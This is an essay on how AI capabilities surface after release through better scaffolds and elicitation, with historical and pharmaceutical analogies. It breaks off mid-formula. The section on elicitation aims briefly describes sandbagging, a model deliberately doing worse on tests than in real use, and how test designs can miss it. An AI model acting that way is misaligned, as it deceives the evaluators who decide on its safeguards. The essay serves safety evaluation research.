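# Capabilities discovered long after release, and what they imply for safety testing before release

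## What a test before release can show

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test, run by the developer or an outside group, of what an AI model can or will do before it is released to users. Companies and regulators rely on these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. But people keep learning new things about models after release, as they have with drugs, computer chips and many older inventions. A late discovery is a use, capability or hazard of a product that becomes known only after the product is released. The more frequent and significant these discoveries are, the less anyone can trust a reassuring test result.

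A small example came in July 2026 from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. In the official set-up, no leading model got past the first level of one of the public games. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cleared all six levels of that game when OpenAI used a different scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had not retrained the model. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's scaffold kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the whole public set rose from 13.3%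 to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later saw a larger difference with a newer model. At the same "high" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning, and the better run cost less than half as much (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because the standard scaffold compares models on equal terms and the other better shows what one model can do. A score therefore describes a model together with its set-up. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can even reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its test conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

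### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal units affect each other. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers can release a model by giving access to it through their own servers, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. After release, everything around the weights can change even if the weights stay the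 same.

Before release, developers look for abilities that could do severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They set a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and test whether the model is near it. The tests mostly use safer tasks as stand-ins for the harmful ones. Testers can't let an amateur build a bioweapon to see whether a model helps, so they may instead check whether it helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen, an example from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

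Test results affect decisions about release. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI has since called the original 2023 version obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's bar for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

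When a developer decides that a model is safe without extra safeguards, it usually bases that decision on something the model failed to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the common forms of this argument. The new model scores below an older one that the developer already judged safe, or it lacks a skill that experts consider a bottleneck to serious harm, or novices who use it in a simulated attack do little better than novices without it.

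### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If a model breaks into a certain kind of server during a test, that one success proves it has the capability. Proving that it lacks the capability would require showing that no prompt, tool, scaffold or budget would work, and testers only ever try some of them. A failed attempt shows only that this method, at this budget, did not find the capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance.

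To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs an upper bound on its capabilities. The developer wants assurance that the model will stay below the threshold no matter who uses it, including people who try harder than the testers did to draw out its capabilities.

Some notation helps here. Let S0 be the score that a model records at release, and let S(t) be the best score that anyone has obtained by time t from the same weights, on the same tasks and with the same scoring. S(t) starts at S0 and never falls, since a better method stays available once somebody has found it. The difference,

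S(t) − S0,

is the elicitation gap. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of, by prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. If the official run counts as S0, GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 25 percentage points on the public ARC games by the end of July 2026.

Now let T be the threshold. A score with S0 < T does not show that the model will remain below T. For that the developer needs a safety margin m such that

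S0 + m < T and m ≥ S(t) − S0

for as long as the decision is meant to hold. The trouble is that S0 is known on the day of release and S(t) is not. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a weak early model, as a case where the margin is plainly wide enough. For stronger models it is hard to rule out that better scaffolds will make them dangerous, so the paper asks for a large margin. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests leaving room for better techniques, or giving test results a limited period of validity.

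The gap does not include gains from a new model. GPT-6 Astra's scores do not measure the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has different weights and its developer can test it separately before release. Light fine-tuning is a borderline case because it alters the weights slightly. It counts towards the gap here because it starts from the released model and costs little compared with training a new one.

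A failed attempt is still evidence of a kind, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much. Compare two hypotheses: the model gives a harmful answer to a share p of test prompts, or to only half that share. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds on the worse hypothesis shrink by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

For a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the factor is about 0.07 if p is 1%, so a clean result is strong evidence. If p is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77. If p is one in 100,000, the factor is about 0.997, and the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result.

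Better testers can do more than longer tests. Suppose a red team (people who play the attacker) runs a campaign that would succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model and one time in ten against a safe one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. On Kaur's figures, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. A failure is stronger evidence the more likely the method was to succeed if the model had the capability. Testers can estimate that likelihood for techniques they know, but not for a scaffold that someone will invent next year. Kaur also finds that a clean result barely changes the odds that some method would work, however many prompts are used. Barnett and Thiergart's position is therefore a little too strict about known attackers in the near term, but roughly right for the years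 after release.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only for the tasks in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. A high score on hacking exercises may understate how well a model could do on those exercises and still overstate what it could do to a company's network.

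### Where later gains come from

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, group the gains that leave the base model unchanged according to what somebody adds to it. They call the gain from extra computing time while the model runs "inference gain". The model can use this time to reason for longer or make many attempts in parallel. With such a technique, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text in which models read and write. Older models gained little from extra time, but reinforcement learning changed that, so the possible size of the gap depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

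Systems gain comes from improving how a model is set up, with tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds, several copies working together, or fine-tuning for a narrow job. The ARC result is an example. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher with the better scaffold while producing about a sixth as much output, so extra computing cannot explain the improvement. Building a good scaffold takes some expertise, but once the method is public, almost anyone with access to the model can use it.

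Asset gain differs in this respect because it requires something the developer and the testers do not have, such as a government's store of undisclosed software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens. Few actors hold such assets. Because the assets are secret, the size of the gain is very hard to estimate, and a developer cannot measure it before release unless the holders cooperate.

In practice the gains combine, and Goemans and colleagues expect "elicitation failure" to become more common, as developers find it harder to bring out before release the capabilities that users bring out afterwards. They use the analysis to argue for rules that cover more than the model itself. They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. The results give this objection some support. Astra with the plain scaffold reached 62.7% at its highest effort setting,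 well above Sol's 38.3% with the better scaffold, though on a different set of games. They reply that cheap gains let more people reach a given level of capability, even if the maximum stays the same. That seems right, but it concerns who can do harm, which the elicitation gap does not measure.

### Two aims of elicitation

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. This appears to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, but the bound is narrower because it applies to particular models in a particular deployment. The essay distinguishes two tasks that testers must do to establish it.

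Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what an adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. A red team stands in for the adversaries, and the bound holds if the team is more capable than they are. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more capable than the lone terrorists they represent. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the same team might well be less capable than a state.

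Generalization-bounding elicitation examines what a model may do when given new inputs, whether or not any user is trying to cause harm. The most discussed concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than in real use. Skilled prompting may not expose this. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks and measure how well it then does, but this can also miss sandbagging. For example, they might have ten such tasks, train on five and test on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is among the five used for testing, its ability may stay hidden.

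*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a more direct method for ordinary inputs. The developer takes real conversations from earlier deployments, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and audits the replies. They can then publish the expected rate of misbehaviour and later compare it with the rate users encounter. This method covers contexts that no tester would have thought of, but past conversations reveal little about uses that people have not yet tried.

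Both bounds also depend on the deployment staying the same. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can repeat the tests as scaffolds improve. For an open-weight model, the red team would have to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", in Redwood's phrase, and no developer can hire such a team.

### New uses, new capabilities and new hazards

The elicitation gap covers only one kind of late discovery, that of a new capability. GPT-5.6 Sol's six levels are an example of this kind alone. The ability was already in the model's weights, a better scaffold brought it out, and the discovery involved no new purpose or harm.

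A new use may require no new ability. Chatbots could hold a friendly conversation from the start, so people could adopt them as companions without any benchmark score rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companion apps have tens of millions of users and that a small share of these users show patterns of increased loneliness. This possible hazard came with a new use, so even a perfect measurement of S(t) would have given no warning of it.

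Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, shows that a hazard can appear without a new capability. Doctors were prescribing the drug for its intended purpose. Kaur counts it among the failures that followed when early drug approvals took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. There had been no study able to detect the harm.

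### From capability to risk

A model that turns out more capable than its test suggested is not automatically more dangerous by the same amount. The Frontier Model Forum proposes combining what a model adds to people's abilities with the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their chance of success in real conditions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats model evaluations as one source among several, and estimates the severity and probability of harm as well. As a rough sketch,

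expected harm ≈ people with access × share who try × chance of success × damage.

A model's capability affects risk mainly by changing the chance that an attack succeeds, and defenses affect that chance too. Suppose an attack requires a design and then a material, and only one attempt in a hundred obtains the material. If a capability discovered after release raises success at the design stage from 30% to 60%, overall success rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The risk doubles, but a gain of 30 percentage points on a test of the design stage adds only 0.3 points to the overall chance of success. If nine attempts in ten obtain the material, the same discovery raises overall success from 27% to 54%.

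Intent matters as much as capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) observes that most people have many "dangerous" capabilities but do not use them dangerously, because norms and incentives hold them back. It recommends that testers look for the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour rather than for the capability alone.

The best score can also understate the risk. A free scaffold that lets thousands of people do what ten experts could already do doesn't change that score, but it increases the number of people who might try. Access is also the factor that a developer can still change after a late discovery, by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. This works only if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

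## The steam engine, the radio and the laser: inventions whose main use came later

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which people who knew a working invention well, including inventors and their customers, failed to foresee its main use. The paper is about economic growth, but its cases matter for safety testing because someone examining the finished product could have made the same mistakes.

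British inventors developed the steam engine in the eighteenth century to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. Later improvements allowed it to drive textile factories and iron mills. In the early nineteenth century it began to power railways and ships, and transport was its main use in the United States before the Civil War. Later in the century, steam engines also generated electricity.

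Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of the radio, expected it to link two points that a wire could not connect, such as a ship and the shore. He thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages over long distances. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Broadcasting to households grew after the First World War, when David Sarnoff promoted it at RCA.

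The laser dates from the early 1960s. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on it, recalled that the patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent it. According to Rosenberg, the lawyers reasoned that light waves had never mattered to communications, so the laser had little bearing on the telephone business. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first to use lasers and optical fiber opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000.

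### Five causes of failed foresight

New technologies usually arrive in a primitive state, and people judge them by their first versions. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at once. According to Rosenberg, IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., rejected the idea in 1949 that computers would have a large market. The common view was that a few machines would meet the whole world's demand. A National Academy of Sciences committee similarly dismissed the jet engine in 1940. It called a gas turbine for aircraft impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one for existing engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

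Some inventions need a second invention before their main use becomes possible. Telephone companies had no particular use for the laser without optical fiber. In the early 1960s, doctors used fiber to look inside the digestive tract, but it could not yet carry telephone traffic. To see the laser's value, the lawyers at Bell Labs would have had to foresee that fiber would become much better and that it could be combined with the laser. Even in 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg calls excellent did not discuss fiber.

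Inventors also tend to work on a narrow problem in one industry, while the largest benefits may come in another that they know little about. The steam engine, for example, moved from mines to railways. Another example is the computer, which Rosenberg suggests did at least as much for airlines as the aviation industry's own research. Engineers used computers to design the wings of the Boeing 747, and airlines used them to sell seats and choose routes that took advantage of high-altitude winds. The better routes probably saved more than $1 billion a year in fuel, but they also depended on weather satellites, which came many years after the first computers.

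A technology can also work before anyone has identified the need it will meet. Marconi understood the technical side of radio, but it was Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education, who saw that households would want news and music from it. Howard Aiken, a computer pioneer at Harvard, similarly misjudged his own field. In 1956 he said it would be "the most amazing coincidence" if a machine for solving differential equations shared its basic logic with one that made out bills for a department store, but the two did share it.

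The remaining cause is that some inventions require a whole new system, but people find it easier to imagine an addition to the existing one. In the 1830s and 1840s, people thought of railways as feeders for the canals. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Factory owners similarly treated the electric motor as an addition to the system they already had.

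### Forty years from the dynamo to the electric factory

A factory of the 1880s took its power from one large steam engine or water wheel. The engine or wheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity changed this arrangement. Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but the early motors just replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

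The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then do without the shafts, put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that output per unit of capital and labor in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The first practical dynamos date from the early 1880s, so the delay was roughly 40 years.

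David and Wright attribute the surge to electricity and changes in the labor market together. Mass immigration from Europe ended in the same period, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept their workers longer.

The 40 years are also a poor measure of how long people take to discover a new use. According to Devine, manufacturers were already building plants with different power systems by the mid to late 1890s. Much of the later delay was financial, because owners did not want to scrap factories that still worked and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. The discovery therefore took perhaps 15 years and its adoption another 25. Someone assessing the electric motor in 1900 could have learned about the better arrangement by asking engineers, even though few factories used it.

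The economist Luc Soete, commenting on Rosenberg's paper, doubted that a 40-year delay would apply to computers, because their prices were falling faster and so they should spread sooner. His doubt applies even more strongly to AI models, because a user can install a new scaffold without replacing a building.

### Which products had changed

The distinction between an unchanged model and a newer one also applies to Rosenberg's cases. As Rosenberg says, Watson's forecast was reasonable for the computers that existed just after the Second World War. The machines that later filled offices and homes were far smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable. Watson failed to predict those improvements, but he did not overlook something ENIAC could already do.

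Aiken's mistake was different because a careful look at the logic of a scientific computer could have revealed it. That logic already suited department-store billing, although engineers still had to do some redesigning.

Rosenberg also gives examples in which the product stayed the same. Aspirin had been on sale for nearly a century before researchers established, in the 1990s, that it reduces heart attacks by thinning the blood. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions, and later for more than 20, including high blood pressure and alcoholism. A pair of telephone wires originally carried one conversation, but the same wires could carry 24 or more after engineers added equipment that let conversations take turns on the line in very short slices.

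The microwave oven is another such case. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, describe how an engineer named Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a component of radar sets, had melted a candy bar in his pocket. The magnetron could heat food before anyone thought of cooking with it. Its patent dates from 1938, and Spencer's patent for the oven from 1950. Exaptation, the term in the paper's title, comes from biology and here means that an existing thing takes on a function it was not designed for.

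| Product | Later use | What had changed | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Factories, railways, ships | The engine itself | A newer model |
| Computer of 1949 | Offices and homes | The machine itself | A newer model |
| Radio | Broadcasting to households | Equipment that could carry speech, then the idea of a mass audience | Mostly a newer model |
| Laser | Long-distance telephone calls | Optical fiber, and lasers too | A new tool, partly a newer model |
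| Electric motor | One motor for each machine | The factory, the price of power, and motors too | A new scaffold, partly a newer model |
| Telephone wires | 24 or more conversations at once | Only the equipment attached to them | The same model with a new scaffold |
| Magnetron | Cooking | The oven built around it | The same model with a new use |
| Aspirin, beta-blockers | Other diseases | Only what doctors knew | The same model, better understood |

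The best-known cases are the least like a fixed AI model. The steam engine that pulled trains was a different machine from the mine pump, so an inspector could have examined it separately before anyone put it on rails. Radio is less clear-cut. Wireless equipment that could carry speech became feasible in the 1910s, but in the last few years before broadcasting began, the idea of using it to reach an audience was still missing. In 1915, the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company still expected it mainly to reach places where nobody could string wires.

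The telephone wires are the closest parallel to the elicitation gap. An engineer who tested them with the original equipment would have measured a capacity of one conversation, so S0 = 1. With the later equipment, the same wires could carry at least 24, so S(t) was at least 24. The first test would have been accurate for the equipment used, but it would have understated what the wires could carry by a factor of at least 24.

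The laser raises a harder problem for testers. Setting aside later improvements to lasers, no test in the early 1960s could have shown their value for telephone calls, because suitable fiber did not exist. More effort would not have helped, just as AI testers cannot test a model with a scaffold that nobody has invented yet.

### How often it happens

Rosenberg calls the evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose cases to include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. He also suggests defining a major innovation by its ability to induce further innovations and investments. An invention that led to nothing new would hardly count as major by that definition, so a list of major innovations will almost automatically include many late discoveries.

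Soete raised the related objection that historians may have taken an interest in these technologies because their effects were so unexpected. He wanted a fuller list of the major technologies of the past two centuries, and asked when and on what basis anyone had judged them major.

Forecasters also overestimate inventions. In another comment on Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr recalled that people in the mid-20th century had expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. He added that 70% of new products on supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months. A list of inventions that people underestimated leaves out such cases.

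None of this matters if the claim is only that capable people can examine a working invention and miss its main use. One sound example proves that. A claim about frequency needs a denominator, which would be all the inventions of a certain kind that appeared in a certain period, including the failures. Researchers would have to draw up the list at the start, write down the expected uses of each invention and then wait a fixed number of years, k. The rate would be

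inventions that gained an important unforeseen use within k years ÷ all inventions on the list.

A dozen famous cases would give a rate of 60% if they came from a list of 20 inventions, but 0.06% if they came from a list of 20,000. A comparison with fixed AI models should also count only new uses of products that had not changed.

Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing come fairly close to such a study. They took a random cross-section of US patents granted in the first half of 1991, 19,076 of them in the main analysis, and followed later patents that cited them until the end of 1999. The patent office assigns each patent to one or more classes according to its function. For a patent i with N later citations, they calculated

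y_i = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N) / N,

where d_j is 1 if the main class of citing patent j differs from every class of the original, and 0 if it does not. A high value means that later inventors built on the patent in fields that nobody had listed when the office granted it. The magnetron and the microwave oven fit this pattern, since the first patent was in a class for electric lamps and discharge devices and the second in a class for food.

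This sample avoids choosing famous successes, but the measure captures only the potential for new uses. The paper says that finding out whether a new use had followed would have required a detailed case study of each invention. The formula also gives no value for a patent that nobody cited, so the least successful inventions drop out. Nine years is also a short time to wait, since the magnetron's use in cooking took more than 11 years to reach a patent and the laser took more than 20 to reach a transatlantic cable.

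The study suggests that the rate varies with the type of product. Inventions whose parts were moderately dependent on each other had the most potential for new functions, while simpler and more tightly connected designs had less. Soete likewise expected more surprises in drug research, which involves much trial and error, than in the design of the next generation of chips. A single rate for all inventions would therefore be a weak guide to AI models, even if someone had measured it.

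Larger studies have started with later work and looked at what it borrowed from other fields. He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, analysed 3.4 million US patents from 1980 to 2010. They measured how much each patent borrowed from distant fields by comparing its text with that of each earlier patent it cited, then multiplying the similarity by the distance between the two fields. The average of each patent's highest score rose by 28 to 39% over the period, depending on the type of technology, so inventors were borrowing more from other fields. Because the study starts with the later patents, it cannot show what share of older inventions found a new use. Ferreira, Reisz and colleagues (2020) studied ideas that moved between scientific fields in *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution*, which they describe as a first step.

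A proper study looks feasible. *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey designed to represent all technical fields in six countries. Researchers contacted the inventors of 27,531 European patents and received answers about 9,017. Researchers could ask a similar group what uses they expect, then survey the same people again 10 and 20 years later. For medicines, *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving* (Adriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, 2017) already counts actual new functions.

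## Medicines after approval: a case where late discoveries have been counted

Medicines are well suited to counting late discoveries because the product stays the same. A tablet sold in 2013 contains the same molecule as one sold in 1998, so any use that doctors found in between was possible from the start. The first use is also on record, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug for named purposes. Doctors can then prescribe it for other purposes, called off-label use, though the company is not allowed to advertise them. Andriani and colleagues estimate that about 21% of US prescriptions are off-label, and as many as 46% for some types of drug, such as heart medicines. Reference works list the later uses, and an international system gives every disease a code. The researchers know of no other industry that catalogues its products' functions in this way.

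### The later uses of 83 drugs

Andriani and colleagues studied the drugs with new active molecules that the FDA approved from 1998 to 2000, except two that they list as withdrawn over safety concerns. The remaining 83 drugs had 151 initial uses. The researchers looked for later uses in DrugDex, a commercial compendium of approved and off-label uses. By 2013 it listed 430 later uses for these drugs, or about five each, excluding those it rated ineffective.

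Many later uses are for diseases similar to the first, since a drug that works on one disease often works on a similar one. To separate these from functionally new uses, the researchers began by measuring the distance between diseases. The disease codes form a tree with 17 broad classes, each divided into subclasses. The distance between two uses is large if they fall in different classes, intermediate if they share a class but not a subclass, and short if they share both. For example, the FDA approved tolcapone for Parkinson's disease, which is in the nervous system class. Doctors also use it for depression, which is in the mental disorders class, so the distance is large. When a use matched several codes, the researchers took the shortest distance, which made them less likely to call the use new.

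The tree can be misleading, however, because a drug that relieves cancer pain may appear under cancer, as though it treated the tumor. Two people therefore checked every pair of first and later uses. They considered the drug's mechanism of action (how it works in the body), the two diseases and the drug's history, and did more research whenever they disagreed. They confirmed about 71% of the large jumps as functionally new but only about 19% of the intermediate ones. The researchers based their main results on these stricter judgments. They also searched publications and patents for signs that anyone already knew of a use when the drug came to market, and ruled out 26 uses because of earlier publications.

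Of the 430 later uses, 179 (42%) counted as functionally new. That is an average of 2.2 per drug, but few drugs were close to the average. Of the 83 drugs, 46 had no functionally new use, while thalidomide had 45. Without thalidomide, the average falls to about 1.6. The counts fit a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values are normal, so a bigger sample might not give a steadier average. For someone assessing a single new drug, it is more useful to know that 37 of the 83 (45%) gained at least one functionally new use within 13 to 15 years of US approval.

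The researchers also rated how much each later use improved treatment. They called a use radical if it provided a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors had treated poorly or not at all. About 20 of the 430 uses qualified. About 95% of those were functionally new, and none was a short distance from the drug's first use. Seven of the radical uses were uses of thalidomide, but about 12 of the remaining 13 were also functionally new. A search limited to diseases similar to the original one would have missed nearly all the radical uses.

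Most of the uses discovered after approval came to light early. The researchers found that the number of uses listed for the drugs approved in 1998 grew by only 20% between 2003 and 2013, so about five in six of the uses listed in 2013 were known within roughly five years of approval.

That figure probably makes discovery look faster than it was. Eighteen of the 83 drugs had been on sale in other countries before the FDA approved them, and thalidomide had first gone on sale four decades before its approval. If all 45 of thalidomide's new uses were on the list by 2003, the count for the other drugs approved in 1998 grew by nearly 30%. DrugDex also leaves out uses that nobody has written up, so the true number of later uses is higher than 430.

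### Why approved uses are fewer

A count of approved uses gives a much lower figure. *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses* (Sahragardjoonegani, Beall and colleagues, 2021) followed 197 drugs that the FDA approved after July 1997 and that had generic competition by May 2020. After coming to market, 64 of them (32%) gained a new approved use. They gained 116 new uses in total, which averages about 0.6 across all 197 drugs, compared with five per drug in the DrugDex count.

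The main reason is that approval costs money. A doctor who reads about a promising off-label use can try it on the next suitable patient, but the FDA will add the use to the label only after somebody has paid for clinical trials. US law encourages companies to run these trials by giving them exclusive rights to the new use for three years, or seven if the disease is rare. The rights are hard to enforce once generics are on sale, because doctors can prescribe a cheap copy for the new use anyway. A drug that was five to ten years away from generic competition had a 1.64% chance per year of gaining a new approved use, compared with 0.08% after generics arrived.

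Lost incentives explain only a small part of the gap between the two counts. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues estimate that without the effect of generic competition, the 197 drugs would have gained 134 new approved uses instead of 116, which is still only about 0.7 per drug. Most of the gap probably consists of off-label uses that no company got approved.

Both counts are imperfect measures of how many uses these drugs have. The count of approved uses leaves out treatments that work but have no sponsor to seek approval. The count of off-label uses may include some that don't work, since earlier research cited by Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues found little or no scientific support for 73% of off-label use. In both studies, discoveries are concentrated in a few products. For example, ten of the 197 drugs account for 43 of the 116 new approved uses.

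### Thalidomide as a hazard and as a treatment

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal synthesized thalidomide in 1954 and was selling it as a sedative by 1956. In animal tests, the drug had caused sleep and had not been lethal even at high doses. The company then printed leaflets recommending it for a long list of conditions and for use by pregnant women, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. Grünenthal had confirmed the drug's safety only in rodents, as *Thalidomide-Revisited* points out, and the disaster that followed taught researchers that species can react differently to the same drug.

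Doctors began to see babies with severely shortened limbs. At the end of 1961, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia suggested that thalidomide was the cause, and Germany and several other countries took it off the market within months. By then about 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Finding the hazard took five years, even though the injuries were conspicuous and unusual. A drug that slightly increased heart attacks, which are already common, would be harder to catch.

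The United States never approved thalidomide as a sedative. *Keeping Myeloma in Check* recounts that Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it at the FDA, was concerned about nerve damage in adults and thought the safety data were inadequate. She could make the right decision without predicting the birth defects because she saw that the company had not produced the evidence to rule out serious harm.

The drug's benefits were also discovered late. In 1964 a doctor named Sheskin gave thalidomide as a sedative to a patient in great pain from erythema nodosum leprosum, an inflammatory complication of leprosy, and the complication itself cleared up. Later, D'Amato, a researcher in Judah Folkman's laboratory, showed that the drug reduces the growth of new blood vessels, and doctors then tested it in patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA approved it for that disease in 2006, in combination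 with the drug dexamethasone, according to *Repurposing medicinal compounds for blood cancer treatment*. This was 50 years after thalidomide first went on sale.

Researchers have found at least seven molecular pathways through which thalidomide acts, and Andriani and colleagues report that nobody had anticipated any of them. The drug's makers in the 1950s therefore could not have predicted its later uses from what was known about sedatives. But a suitable test could have revealed the main hazard, because the drug was already harming the children of women who took it as the leaflets advised.

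### How often new safety problems appear

Nicholas Downing and colleagues counted late discoveries of harm among the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that 71 of the medicines (32%) had a total of 123 safety events. Three of the events were withdrawals, 61 were new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), and 59 were FDA safety communications. Fricker, writing for the medical news site ecancer, reported that the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

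*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a newer, larger study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, followed all 560 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 through the end of 2024. The FDA had taken at least one safety action on 130 of them, or 23.2%. This share is lower partly because the FDA had approved the most recent medicines only five years before the study ended. Of the 130 first actions, 91 came within five years of approval and 39 came later. The number of later actions will probably grow as the newer medicines age.

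These shares depend heavily on how serious a problem must be to count. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied 52 cancer drugs that had reached the market on early evidence. They found later safety actions for 36 of them, including ordinary warnings and precautions that the FDA added to labels. Only six of the 52 received a new boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

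| Study | Medicines | What counts as a late discovery | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriani and colleagues | 83 | A functionally new use | 45% |
| Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues | 197 | A new approved use | 32% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 23% |
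| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 | Any of these, or an ordinary new warning | 69% |

Only 1.4% of the medicines in the study by Doernberg and colleagues were withdrawn, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. So nearly all late discoveries changed how doctors used a medicine but didn't remove it from the market.

Some safety actions concern hazards that were already known. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers US drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018 and lists 31 that had a serious safety event after approval. In 23 of these cases, the FDA strengthened a boxed warning that the drug already carried. The testers had seen the danger but had underestimated it or described it incompletely.

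### What a trial can miss

Simple arithmetic explains why careful trials still leave so much to find. Suppose that a drug harms each patient independently with probability p. The chance that a trial with n patients includes no case of the harm is

(1 − p)^n.

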